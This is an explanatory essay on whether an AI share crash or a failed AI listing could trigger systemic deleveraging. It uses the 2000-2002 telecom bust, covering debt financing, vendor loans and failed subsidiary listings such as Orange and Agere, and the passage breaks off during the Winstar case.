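# Would a failed AI listing or an AI share crash cause a systemic deleveraging? The evidence from the telecom bust of 2000–2002

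## What separates a share price crash from a systemic deleveraging?

A share price crash is a large, fast fall in what investors will pay for companies. It makes shareholders poorer, and they may spend less as a result, but it does not by itself force anyone to sell assets or cut lending. In a systemic deleveraging, many indebted holders sell assets or cut their lending at once. Their sales cause further losses, and credit shrinks even for borrowers unconnected to the first loss. A crash can set off a deleveraging, but does not always do so.

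Artificial intelligence raises the question because of how companies now pay for data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which AI models run. According to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, a rising share of this spending is financed by long-term debt and by complex arrangements that keep borrowing off companies' balance sheets. If investors had paid for everything by buying shares, they would lose their money in a collapse, but the damage would mostly end there. With debt, how far the losses spread also depends on who lent the money and whether those lenders had borrowed too.

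### Who loses first when a company fails

A share is part of a company's ownership, and the company does not have to pay shareholders a fixed amount or repay them by a set date. Loans and bonds are debts, so the company must pay interest and return what it borrowed on agreed dates, whatever its share price. A loan normally comes from one bank or fund, or a small group of them, while a bond splits the debt into pieces that investors can trade. Either can be secured, meaning the lender may seize a named asset, such as a building or computer chips, if the company does not pay.

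When a company fails, the law ranks these claims. Secured lenders collect first, up to the value of the asset behind their loan. Unsecured creditors, who usually include bondholders, suppliers and landlords, divide what remains. Shareholders get something only if every creditor has been paid in full. Suppose a company owes 40 on a well-secured loan and 40 on unsecured bonds, and its assets sell for 60. The secured lender gets 40, the bondholders share the other 20, a recovery rate of 50%, and the shareholders get nothing.

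Shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. A company's market value can fall by 60% without its lenders losing any money, provided it still earns enough to pay them. But lenders to a company that spends more than it earns and covers the gap by selling new shares are also at risk if investors stop buying those shares.

### How borrowing turns a loss into a sale

Leverage is the ratio of a holder's assets to its own capital. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) gives as its first example a household with a house worth 100 and a mortgage of 90. The household's own capital is 10, so its leverage is 100/10, or 10. If the house loses value, the mortgage stays at 90 and the whole loss comes out of the household's capital.

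Now take three holders, each with assets of 100, and let each lose 2% of them.

| Holder | Own capital at the start | Debt | Capital after the loss | Leverage after the loss | Sale needed to restore the old leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with no debt | 100 | 0 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| Fund with leverage of 2 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 2.04 | 2 |
| Firm with leverage of 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 1.3 | 73.5 | 58 |

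The firm in the bottom row has lost 60% of its capital. At thirty times leverage, the 1.3 it has left can support assets of only 40, so it sells 58 of its remaining 98 to repay debt. In general, the sale equals the loss multiplied by one less than the leverage ratio. Adrian and Shin do the same calculation at a leverage of 10, where a loss of 1 leads to a sale of 9.

Only some borrowers restore their old leverage ratio after a loss. A family whose house loses value normally stays put and lets its leverage rise. Adrian and Shin found that pattern for households in US data from 1963 to 2006, while commercial banks behaved roughly as if they aimed at a fixed ratio. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, raised leverage in good times and cut it in bad ones, so a loss led them to sell more than the table implies.

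The table also leaves out how the sales affect prices. If selling 58 lowers the value of the firm's remaining 40 by 1%, the firm loses another 0.4 and has to sell 11.6 more. A 3.3% drop would wipe out its capital. Everyone else who owns the same asset also takes a loss, but the investor with no debt can hold or buy more.

Whether a default starts a chain of sales depends largely on how much the holder of the debt has itself borrowed. If a heavily indebted data centre company defaults and a pension fund with no borrowings holds the debt, the fund takes the loss and sells nothing. If the firm in the bottom row holds it, even a modest default is enough to start a chain of sales.

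### Four ways a loss spreads

The fastest route from a share price crash to a systemic deleveraging is through margin calls and fire sales. An investor who buys a security on credit pledges it to the lender, who lends less than its full price. The investor must cover the difference, known as the margin or haircut. When the price falls, the lender demands more cash, and an investor who has none must sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, distinguish two feedback loops. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce investors' capital, so they sell, and prices fall again. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to volatile prices by raising the margin itself, so even investors with small losses have to cut their holdings. In October 1987, the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A margin spiral can start when lenders cannot tell a temporary shortage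 of buyers from bad news about the asset. If they know that a price is low only because buyers are briefly scarce, they can safely ask for less margin, since the price is likely to recover.

Geanakoplos (2009) argues in *The Leverage Cycle* that the market sets how much leverage lenders allow, just as it sets interest rates, and that changes in leverage move asset prices. In calm years, small down payments let the most optimistic buyers bid up prices with borrowed money. After frightening news, lenders demand much larger down payments, just when those buyers have lost the most.

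Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) gives the standard explanation for why somebody richer does not step in and pay a fair price. The buyers who can make best use of a specialised asset are usually other firms in the same industry, and the slump that ruined the seller has probably left them short of cash too. For example, a distressed airline sells its planes when other airlines are also losing money, so the planes go to outsiders, who pay less.

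A firm can fail when lenders withdraw its short-term funding, even if its assets would have covered its debts given time. Before 2008, much of the lending between financial firms was through repos, which are short loans (often overnight) against securities. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012), who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, describes how this market seized up. Lenders began to fear that they would end up holding the securities instead of cash. Some would lend only a smaller share of the securities' value and others stopped lending, so borrowers had to sell into markets with few buyers.

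The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed this way in March 2008, with more capital than its regulator required. One objection is that runs mostly hit weak firms, and that a forced sale would have exposed Bear Stearns as insolvent anyway. Morris and Shin (2008), in *Financial Regulation in a System Context*, accept that a firm's weakness matters but argue that its creditors' nervousness does too. They rework a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers in which each investor has put $10 into a borrower. Those who stay earn $1 if the borrower survives and lose their $10 if it fails, and it survives if two thirds of all the investors stay. Summers thought staying looked fairly robust. In Morris and Shin's benchmark, investors run when two fractions add up to more than one: the share of investors who must stay, and the loss from staying wrongly divided by the payoff of success. Here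 the first is 2/3 and the second is 10/11 (a $10 loss against an $11 payoff), so the investors run.

Long-term debt protects borrowers from sudden demands for repayment. The holder of a ten-year bond cannot ask for the money back next week, although the borrower will have to find new lenders in year ten. Funds that let their investors withdraw can face sudden demands for cash even if they have borrowed little. Fortune (2026), reporting on a BIS warning, noted that withdrawal requests had already forced some funds that lend directly to companies to sell assets.

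Counterparties can suffer direct losses without a panic. A counterparty is the other party to a contract, such as a landlord whose tenant stops paying or an insurer that promised to cover a default. How far the loss spreads depends on its size relative to the counterparty's capital. Suppose a lender with assets of 100 and capital of 10 recovers half of what it lent to a failed company. If it had lent 8, it would lose 4 and survive, though weakened. If it had lent 25, it would lose 12.5 and fail, and its own creditors would then face losses. Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event, can put such losses in unexpected places. Bernanke points to the insurer AIG, where a lightly supervised derivatives unit ran up major losses, and to large firms that could not add up their own exposures, particularly those off their balance sheets.

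When lenders refuse new credit, the trouble spreads to people who had no stake in the original investment. Morris and Shin illustrate this with two banks. One suffers losses on some of its loans and prudently reduces its lending to fit its smaller capital. The cuts include a loan to the second bank, whose finances have not changed. If the second bank cannot replace the money, it must cut its own lending or sell assets, and to it the first bank's prudence looks just like a run. A manufacturer with no link to the losing investment then finds that its bank will not renew a loan, or will renew it only at a much higher credit spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over government bonds of the same maturity.

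### 2000, 2008 and a test

By Bernanke's figures, the fall of dot-com shares from 2000 destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth. It brought a short, mild recession with no major financial instability, and telecom companies' defaults in the same bust did not bring down the banks. Losses on subprime mortgages, the home loans to risky borrowers that set off the 2008 crisis, came to hundreds of billions of dollars, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen put at about 5% of the stock market's value. Bernanke attributes the difference in outcome to who held the losses. Dot-com losses fell on many kinds of investor, while mortgage losses were "heavily concentrated among relatively few, highly leveraged companies" that relied on short-term funding. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) puts the leverage of the firms holding the risky assets at 30 to 40 times or more, which is the bottom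 row of the table or worse. Furman adds that many people already worried about house prices in 2006, but few worried about the top-rated securities that banks had made from the mortgages, which were the collateral for the overnight loans.

Two episodes are too few to show that leverage among financial firms explains the whole difference between them. American households also owed far more in 2008, with debt peaking at about 98% of GDP on Furman's numbers, and a family with a large mortgage may have to cut its spending when a shareholder would not. But the comparison does rule out the size of the initial loss as a guide. It suggests that a crash becomes a systemic deleveraging only if indebted holders have to sell or stop lending and unrelated borrowers also lose credit.

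A hedge fund that dumps AI shares after a margin call meets only the first part. It is also not enough for AI companies to pay more to borrow, since lenders ought to charge more when a business looks riskier. The second part is hard to judge because lending also falls in an ordinary recession, when companies want fewer loans. Better evidence would be lenders turning away sound borrowers, or charging them spreads that their prospects do not explain.

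### The borrowers and lenders behind AI data centres

Hyperscalers are the largest owners of cloud data centres. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) lists Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among them. Most of these companies have large profits from other businesses. Neoclouds are newer, weaker borrowers that use debt to buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is the usual example.

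A project vehicle is a separate company set up to own one data centre and borrow against it. In the common arrangement BIS describes, sponsors put in some of the money, and the vehicle raises the rest by selling debt privately to funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a long-term commitment to buy computing capacity, and its payments service the debt. Most of the borrowing stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although it may have given guarantees that bring part of the risk back. Banks also provide the vehicles with funding lines.

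Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers outside the banks and the public bond markets. Doerr (2026), in *Financing the digital economy*, describes it as lending against cash flows and intangible assets, which suits technology companies with few buildings or machines to pledge. Some of these lenders are business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend to mid-sized companies and disclose their loans. BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) suggests that BDCs' low leverage and secured lending may limit how far losses spread, but finds that a few large BDCs lend to a shared pool of borrowers. Fortune quotes a BIS warning that a larger shock, such as a sharp AI-led repricing, "could trigger a more widespread credit crunch."

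### What counts as a failed listing

A company lists when it first offers its shares to the public on a stock exchange. Investment banks gauge demand, agree an offer price with the company and sell the shares. Anyone can then trade them. The company receives the money from newly issued shares, and early investors or employees receive the money from any of their own shares they sell.

A listing can fail because the company withdraws the offering or postpones it in the hope of better markets. Either way, the company does not get the cash it planned on, and must turn to private investors or lenders, or spend less. An offering can also go ahead at a price far below plan. A company that hoped to raise 20 billion by selling 200 million shares at 100 each gets only 12 billion if the price is 60. To raise the full 20 billion, it would have to issue about 333 million shares, which would leave its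 existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

In the remaining form of failed listing, which looks worst in the headlines, the shares sell at the planned price but soon trade below it. The company has the money it raised and can pay its bills. The buyers bear the loss, but they do not have to sell unless they bought with borrowed money. The company may still suffer later if it needs to raise more, and so may others waiting to list, because investors who have just lost money on one AI company are likely to offer less for the next.

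## How was the telecom boom of the late 1990s paid for?

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build far more network than their customers turned out to need. Publicly traded US carriers raised their annual capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004) by Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Doms estimates that these companies accounted for most of the growth in US business spending on information technology in 2000.

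### Why companies built so much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. Many new carriers started up, hoping to lease lines and equipment from the regional phone companies and sell service to homes and businesses. Others laid long-distance fibre-optic cable between cities. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997. It argues that the boom makes sense only in light of the changes in law and technology, which left forecasts of the market highly uncertain and, as it turned out, badly wrong.

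Doms counted four firms with nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. The country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Twenty long-haul carriers served Chicago and twenty served Minneapolis, which had about five in 1990. A consultant interviewed by Gerena, who wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, remembered that companies dug trenches on every major street in Washington, D.C., each laying fibre beside what another had laid a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

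Meanwhile, each strand of fibre, a thread of glass that carries data as light, could carry far more. Before 1996 one strand carried a single beam. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing sends many wavelengths of light down the same strand, each as a separate channel. In 1996 the best systems had eight channels of 2.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 20. By 2000 they had 160 channels and a total of 400 gigabits per second. A company and its competitors could all multiply the capacity of their existing cables by twenty without laying new ones.

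Doms points out that a sensible manager might still have laid too much fibre. Most of the cost is in digging the trench, so it is cheaper to add spare strands while the trench is open than to dig again in five years. A network that reaches twenty cities is also worth more than two separate networks of ten, so companies that built had reason to build big. And each firm hoped to finish before its rivals and win the market. The low use of the fibre is therefore weak evidence that any one company was irrational. But ten companies reasoned the same way, and together they built the same routes many times over.

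### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The forecasts behind the network building relied partly on a false growth rate. Throughout the boom, people in the industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecom regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T Labs, found in *Internet growth* (2000) that traffic was really doubling about once a year. In a 2010 message to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko linked the 100-day claim to the carrier WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet.

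The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been roughly true for a short time. Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, estimates that the main US internet networks carried 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, a ninety-fold rise in two years, or a doubling about every 112 days. Growth then slowed to about one doubling a year, and by December 2000 traffic had reached between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month. So in the four years when companies were laying most of the fibre, traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold.

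Over the same four years, the length of fibre routes rose by a factor of 2.2 and the capacity of the best equipment by a factor of 20, so the network's potential capacity grew roughly 45-fold, not counting spare strands. Comparing this with the growth of internet traffic is crude, because the networks also carried phone calls and private data, and much of the fibre never received the equipment needed to use it. But the comparison shows how much the traffic claim mattered. Potential capacity grew two or three times as much as actual internet traffic, while anyone who believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days would have concluded that the industry was building far too little.

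### Bonds, loans and shares

The Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers that meets at the BIS, published the best count of the borrowing in *IT innovations and financing patterns* (2002). The committee added up the bonds and syndicated loans (large loans shared among several banks) that telecom companies announced worldwide.

| Year | Bonds ($ billion) | Syndicated loans ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
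|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 52.7 | 138.7 | 191.4 |
| 1999 | 83.6 | 167.8 | 251.4 |
| 2000 | 119.4 | 333.8 | 453.2 |
| 2001 | 145.4 | 215.3 | 360.7 |
| 1998–2001 | 401.1 | 855.6 | 1,256.7 |

US borrowers took $510 billion of this and EU borrowers $503 billion. Noam (2006) also puts the industry's accumulated worldwide debt at more than $1 trillion.

These gross figures overstate the new money. A company that took a bank loan in March and repaid it with a bond in October appears in the table twice, and some of the loans were credit lines that the borrower may never have used. *Financing of Publicly-Traded “New Economy” Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001), a Federal Reserve Board paper based on company accounts, is a better guide to the net increase, at least in the United States. The debts of listed US carriers doubled from about $189 billion at the end of 1997 to $380 billion at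 the end of 2000, but this $191 billion increase is much smaller than the gross totals might suggest.

Antoniewicz separates the established carriers from the riskier ones. The established carriers had investment-grade credit ratings and made money from their existing customers. They sold about $21 billion of bonds a year, net of repayments, from 1998 to 2000. Some of their borrowing paid for takeovers rather than construction. AT&T, for example, issued large amounts of short-term debt in 2000 to buy the cable company MediaOne.

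The riskier group, mostly newcomers, had speculative-grade credit ratings or none. Agencies give these ratings to borrowers with a substantial chance of default. Investors demand a higher interest rate on such borrowers' bonds, which are known as high-yield or junk bonds. From the start of 1998 to the middle of 2000, this group raised about $85 billion on net. Half came from bonds, a quarter from selling shares, and a quarter from other borrowing, which Antoniewicz believes was mainly from banks. Over the same period, the companies spent about $53 billion on their networks and added $29 billion to their cash and short-term investments.

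As a group, these carriers did not earn enough to cover even their running costs. Many had issued zero-coupon bonds, on which the borrower pays no cash interest at first. Cash payments on a large batch from 1997 and 1999 were due to start in 2003, by which time the networks were supposed to have customers. Telecom bonds grew to nearly a quarter of all US high-yield bonds outstanding.

### Europe's mobile licences

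European carriers ran up much of their debt buying licences for networks they had not yet built. Governments auctioned the right to use radio frequencies for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, which were meant to offer fast internet access and video. IJGlobal's *Cash or Credit?* reported that the British auction raised £22.5 billion. The German auction raised €50 billion, five times the government's projection, according to Institutional Investor's *The 2000 Deals of the Year*. By December 2000 the Banque de France put total spending on European licences at $136 billion (CNNMoney, 2000).

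A phone company could earn nothing from a licence until it had also paid for masts and switches and found customers. Germany used the money from its licence sale to reduce the federal debt, so in effect part of the government's debt moved to phone companies, which were much less certain to be able to repay it.

Bond investors and banks supplied the money. In 2000, European telecom companies issued $85.4 billion of bonds, which Institutional Investor reports was 46% of all international bonds sold by European companies that year. According to Bank of England figures cited in the same article, telecom borrowing rose from 6% of the syndicated loan market in 1999 to 20% in 2000. Banks charged the biggest companies very little for the risk. France Télécom borrowed €30 billion to buy the mobile operator Orange and paid a margin of 0.325 to 0.425 percentage points over the benchmark rate, according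 to the Association of Corporate Treasurers. That margin comes to roughly €100 million to €130 million a year.

In December 2000 the Bank of England (2000) listed "a substantial build-up of debt in the telecoms sector" among the reasons financial risks had probably increased. But it judged that the financial systems of industrial countries were still generally robust.

### Suppliers who lent to their own customers

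Some new carriers could not borrow enough from banks or bondholders, and the companies that made their equipment lent them the money instead. In vendor financing, a supplier lends to its own customers, or guarantees their debts, so that they can buy its products. (The circular deals of the AI boom are a relative, in which the supplier buys a stake in its customer.)

Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, was among the largest of these lenders. The magazine CFO, citing the investment bank Lehman Brothers, put Lucent's customer-financing commitments at $7.2 billion in March 2000, or about 19% of the previous financial year's sales. Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* gives $8.1 billion as the total credit Lucent extended. Antoniewicz, working from Lucent's year-end accounts, finds no more than $5.5 billion of commitments, with only about $2 billion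 lent. The estimates refer to different dates, and commitments may include money that customers had not yet borrowed. The Canadian company Nortel had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and cut them to $2.8 billion within three months, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Suppose a supplier spends 60 on making a switch, sells it to a new carrier for 100, and lends the carrier the whole price. The supplier can report sales of 100 and a profit of 40, but it has paid out 60 in cash and received none. It holds an IOU for 100 from a company that may have no profits and, if it took security, a claim on the switch, which is now used. If the carrier fails and the supplier recovers 14, it must write off 86, which turns the reported profit of 40 into a loss of 46.

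The recovery of 14 is close to a real case. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. By December the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. If Nortel had lent the full $150 million and collected the entire bid, it would have recovered 14% of its money.

Accounting rules limited this somewhat. RCR Wireless News' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers* described a US rule under which a supplier that lent to a customer with no other source of income could not book the sale until the customer paid or the supplier sold the loan. This gave suppliers a reason to sell the loans, but banking rules made many of them unprofitable for banks to buy. eWeek found that accounting practice varied, with some vendor-financed deals recorded as current revenue, others as future revenue, and others in the supplier's finance arm. Investors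 could not easily tell how much of a supplier's sales growth the supplier had financed itself.

When Martina Hund-Mejean joined Lucent as treasurer, she found that the sales staff had pushed the finance department aside, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). The salespeople ignored warnings about customers' credit and offered loans to close deals, which kept revenue growing at the double-digit rates that Wall Street liked. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000.

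Suppliers lent partly out of recklessness and partly because one that refused could lose the order to one that agreed. In Euromoney's *Vendor finance*, Kevin Buehler of McKinsey called the practice "rational to some extent" for companies competing for the next generation of equipment sales. But suppliers also tended to get the customers whom other lenders had turned down. Euromoney's *Equipment suppliers dial in to customer risk* described how, as banks and bond investors pulled back from the sector, operators that had spent their money on 3G licences looked to equipment makers to pay for the networks.

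Most of the industry's credit came from banks and bondholders. Vendor financing, which gets a lot of attention in accounts of the bust, was much smaller. Nobody has a full total, but the largest figures for Lucent and Nortel, plus $1.2 billion at Motorola and the $2 billion that Cisco had available, come to around $15 billion. That is about 1% of the bonds and loans in the table. It is a larger share, about 13%, of the $116 billion that speculative-grade US carriers owed at the end of 2000, and this comparison is relevant because vendor loans typically went to start-ups.

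### How high share prices reassured lenders

Lenders normally look at a borrower's income. Many of these borrowers had almost none, but they did have high share prices. A company with debts of 20 and shares worth 80 on the stock market appears to be worth 100, so it looks as if its value could fall by 80% before its lenders lost money. A bank that reasons this way might lend another 20, and more again if the share price doubled, even if the company had gained no customers.

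The Committee on the Global Financial System described market value used in this way as "implicit" collateral. But a lender cannot seize a company's market capitalisation, which only reflects the current share price. If investors lose confidence and the price falls, the lender still has a claim on the fibre network, but much of that network is unused.

Some lenders used a company's share price to estimate its risk of default. In models that follow the economist Robert Merton, a lender receives the full debt or the company's worth, whichever is smaller. Lenders using these models estimate what the company is worth, and how much that might change, from the price and volatility of its shares. A high and steady share price produces a low estimated risk of default, and so a lower interest rate. When the price falls and becomes erratic, the estimated risk rises quickly.

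Lenders also depended on share prices for repayment. Banks made bridging loans, which are meant to last only until the borrower can raise long-term money, on the assumption that telecom companies would repay them by selling shares. Such a loan is safe as long as investors will buy the shares. If the share sale fails, the bank is left with a long-term loan it never intended to make, to a company that has just shown it cannot raise money elsewhere.

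Even the debt ratios that looked cautious in company accounts depended partly on share prices. Antoniewicz found that the established US carriers kept their debt at around 31% of their assets for several years. Their debt doubled from $128 billion in 1995 to $263 billion in 2000, but the ratio held steady because their recorded assets grew as well. Some of that growth probably came from takeovers that they paid for with their own highly priced shares. Many also held stakes in telecom and internet start-ups that could become worthless.

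It is hard to say how much high share prices increased lending. Bankers and shareholders had heard the same claims about internet traffic, and their optimism could have produced both the high prices and the easy credit. The bridging loans are the clearest evidence of a direct link, because repaying them depended on selling shares.

The mechanism also worked in reverse. If the shares in the example fall from 80 to 20, the debt of 20 rises from a fifth of the company's apparent value to half. Lenders become reluctant just when selling new shares has become expensive or impossible, so a company that spends more than it earns loses both sources of money. Banks filled the gap for a while in 2000. Between the second and fourth quarters of that year, bond issues by technology and telecom companies fell by half while their syndicated loans doubled, probably in part because the companies were drawing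 on credit lines that banks had promised them earlier.

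## What happened when telecom companies could no longer raise money?

Telecom companies lost their sources of funding over about two years. Share prices fell from March 2000, and by early 2001 investors were buying few new shares and demanding more interest on bonds. Carriers cut equipment orders, and defaults peaked in 2002.

Shares in KPN, the Dutch national phone company, reached a record €75.63 on 6 March 2000. They had fallen to €24.92 when KPN announced a sale of new shares later that year, according to The Irish Times' *KPN Telecom to raise up to €6bn*. Lucent's shares also peaked in March 2000, at $71.25, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal. By the end of March 2001 they cost about $10, and its shareholders had lost more than $180 billion in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&P May Cut Lucent Debt Rating to Junk*.

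The market for new shares shrank almost as fast. The law firm WilmerHale counted 142 initial public offerings in the United States in the first quarter of 2000 and 20 a year later (*First Quarter 2001 IPO Market Review*). The money raised fell from $32.2 billion to $8.2 billion. Three large offerings accounted for almost 85% of the 2001 total, leaving about $1.3 billion for the other 17 companies.

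The bond market never closed completely. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports $88.2 billion of new US junk bonds in 2001 and $65.6 billion in 2002. Big phone companies could still borrow if they paid enough. New carriers with no profits, which needed fresh money every year, had far fewer lenders.

### Orange, February 2001

Several large companies tried to pay down their debts by selling shares in a subsidiary. These sales are the closest precedent for a failed AI listing. The first was France Télécom's sale of shares in Orange.

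France Télécom had borrowed money to buy Orange in 2000, and under the takeover deal it also had to find about €14 billion to buy back shares from the seller, Vodafone. Early in 2000 some people thought Orange might be worth €100 billion to €150 billion. After several postponements, France Télécom offered Orange shares at €11.50 to €13.50, then cut the range to €9.50 to €11. It settled on €10, which valued Orange at €48 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Orange shares priced at 10 euros in IPO*. That price was 13% below the bottom of the first range.

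Accountancy Age's *Orange IPO falls flat in Paris* put the proceeds of Orange's IPO at €7.2 billion, about half of what France Télécom needed to pay Vodafone. Euromoney's *Seeing red over Orange* recorded that the shares fell to €9.40 on their first day and €8.82 on their second. Within three days of the first trade, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had cut France Télécom's credit rating. BBC News' *Orange float causes credit downgrade* (2001) reported Moody's reasoning that lower valuations limited the company's ability to reduce its debt by selling assets.

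France Télécom made up the difference by borrowing. In March it set out to sell $7 billion to $8 billion of bonds, received bids for $32 billion, and sold $16.4 billion. Internet News' *France Telecom's Bond Sale Raises US $16.4 Billion* (2001) attributed the demand to yields as high as 8.5%. At that rate, interest on the whole amount would be $1.4 billion a year. The bonds solved the immediate shortage of cash, but they added to the debt that the failed listing was supposed to reduce.

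Two years later France Télécom owed €68 billion and had to raise €15 billion from its shareholders by offering them new shares at 28% below the market price (Vaughan-Adams, 2003, *France Telecom launches record €15bn rights*). Unlike a private company, it had the French state as a shareholder, which owned about 56% of it and agreed to put in about €9 billion.

### T-Mobile and KPN Mobile

Deutsche Telekom and KPN had also hoped to cut their debts by listing their mobile businesses, and Orange's poor share sale made that harder. Both companies' shares fell around 3% on the day Orange began trading, according to Tech Monitor. Euromoney described telecom chief executives asking their finance directors for a "plan B".

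Deutsche Telekom owed about €65 billion and had promised to cut this to €50 billion by the end of 2002. It was counting on €10 billion from listing T-Mobile. In July 2001 it ruled out a listing that year, according to HeraldNet's *VoiceStream acquisition weighs down new owner* (2001). The next year its chief executive admitted that the listing might not happen in 2002 either. The Irish Times' *Deutsche Telekom may delay float* reported that the company's shares fell more than 5% and its bonds fell sharply. It then gave up on listing T-Mobile in the first half of 2002.

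Orange was only partly to blame. Deutsche Telekom first postponed the listing in 2000, when its purchase of the US operator VoiceStream complicated the paperwork, according to The Irish Times' *T-Mobile flotation postponed*. To cut its debt, Deutsche Telekom had also needed to sell its cable network, but competition authorities blocked that deal, DW noted.

In 2001 Deutsche Telekom sold its shares in the US carrier Sprint and issued €8 billion of bonds. It still owed €62.1 billion at the end of the year. The Independent's *Deutsche Telekom slashes dividend by 40%* reported that the company then proposed to cut its dividend by 40%, reduced its investment plans, and gave itself until the end of 2003 to reach its €50 billion debt target.

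KPN's net debt was €22.8 billion, mainly because it had bought the German operator E-Plus and expensive 3G licences, according to Eurofound's *Mass redundancies announced at KPN*. In the summer of 2000, the Japanese carrier NTT DoCoMo had paid €5 billion for 15% of KPN's mobile arm, which valued the whole business at about €33 billion. KPN planned to list the business but never did. By late 2002 DoCoMo had written its stake down to zero, and Light Reading's *DoCoMo's Purse Stays Shut* predicted that DoCoMo would refuse to invest more.

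KPN's merger talks with the Belgian phone company Belgacom collapsed at the end of August 2001, and three weeks later S&P cut KPN's rating to the last step above junk. KPN announced 4,800 job cuts in October. In December it sold €5 billion of new shares in the parent company, with banks committed to buying any that investors did not want. This timeline comes from the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *KPN €5bn 'hard' underwritten offer of primary stock*. The low share price was bad for existing owners, but KPN did not have to repay the money. Its net debt fell from €22 billion in September 2001 to €13.9 billion a year later, according to Euromoney's *KPN*.

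### Agere, March 2001

Lucent's sale of shares in Agere, its microchip and optical components business, went wrong in a less visible way. Lucent wanted to separate from Agere completely by first selling some of the shares to the public and later giving the rest to its own shareholders. Morgan Stanley, the lead bank on the sale, had lent Lucent money by buying its short-term debt. Lucent planned to give Morgan Stanley a block of Agere shares to sell, and in return the bank would cancel about $2.5 billion of that debt.

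Agere Systems, a Lucent spin-off, first planned to sell 370 million shares at $15 to $20 each, for $5.6 billion to $7.4 billion. It later planned to sell 500 million at $12 to $14, and finally 600 million at $6 to $7 (Renaissance Capital, *Lucent spin-off, Agere Systems, revises IPO terms for the third time*, 2001). Beltran's *Agere IPO raises $3.6B* (2001) reports that the shares sold for $6 on 27 March, raising $3.6 billion.

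The last price cut hurt Lucent much more than Agere. Under the $12 to $14 plan, Agere was to sell 300 million new shares and Lucent 200 million of the shares it already owned. *Agere Systems Halves Planned IPO* (Shepard, 2001) reported that Agere then doubled the number of new shares and Lucent withdrew its own. Because the price was halved, Agere's expected proceeds stayed at $3.75 billion after costs. Lucent had planned to use its 200 million shares, worth $2.6 billion at the middle of the old range, to pay off its debt to Morgan Stanley. It was left with only an arrangement under which the bank could choose to cancel about $500 million of debt in exchange for 90 million shares.

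Agere closed at $6.02 on its first day of trading, when the Nasdaq index fell 6%. One analyst quoted in CNN Money's *Agere edges up in debut* (2001) thought it was a good sign that Morgan Stanley could raise so much in such a market. First-day trading was a poor guide to the damage, because Lucent had lost about $2 billion of debt relief even though the share buyers had lost nothing.

S&P reacted that same day by putting Lucent's rating under review for a cut to junk. The Los Angeles Times reported that a cut would force some money managers to sell Lucent's bonds because their rules barred them from owning junk. Unlike a margin call, such a rule can force investors to sell even if they have not borrowed. Lucent's bonds maturing in 2029 were already trading at 69 cents on the dollar.

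Lucent repaid Morgan Stanley within a month anyway, and looked for cash elsewhere. In March analysts had thought its optical fibre business might sell for $5 billion. In July Lucent agreed to sell it for $2.75 billion, announced up to 20,000 more job cuts and ended its dividend (Woods, 2001, *Lucent*). Lucent also missed an earnings target that its lenders had set as a condition for separating from Agere, which delayed the separation. *Lucent completes Agere spin-off* (Lightwave) put the delay at nine months.

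None of the four parent companies went bankrupt. They had large existing businesses, and three were national phone companies with millions of paying customers. Each made up the shortfall with a mix of bonds, new shares, asset sales and spending cuts. So a company with other income could survive a failed listing, though the failure hurt its shareholders and staff. These cases are weaker evidence about a company that loses money and has nothing else to sell.

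They also give only a little evidence that unrelated companies lost access to money. In the week of the Agere sale, QK Healthcare, a healthcare products distributor, withdrew its offering because of poor market conditions, Beltran reported. But the whole share market was falling, so QK might have withdrawn even if Agere had sold well.

### Winstar and Lucent

Winstar was a carrier that sold phone and internet service to businesses, using radio links instead of cables, and it had no older business to fall back on. Its failure in April 2001 shows how losses passed between a borrower and the supplier that had financed it. *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), a US appeals court opinion, sets out the history.

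In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line to build a network. Winstar had to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year, and 70% after that. Lucent also got a claim on nearly all of Winstar's assets.

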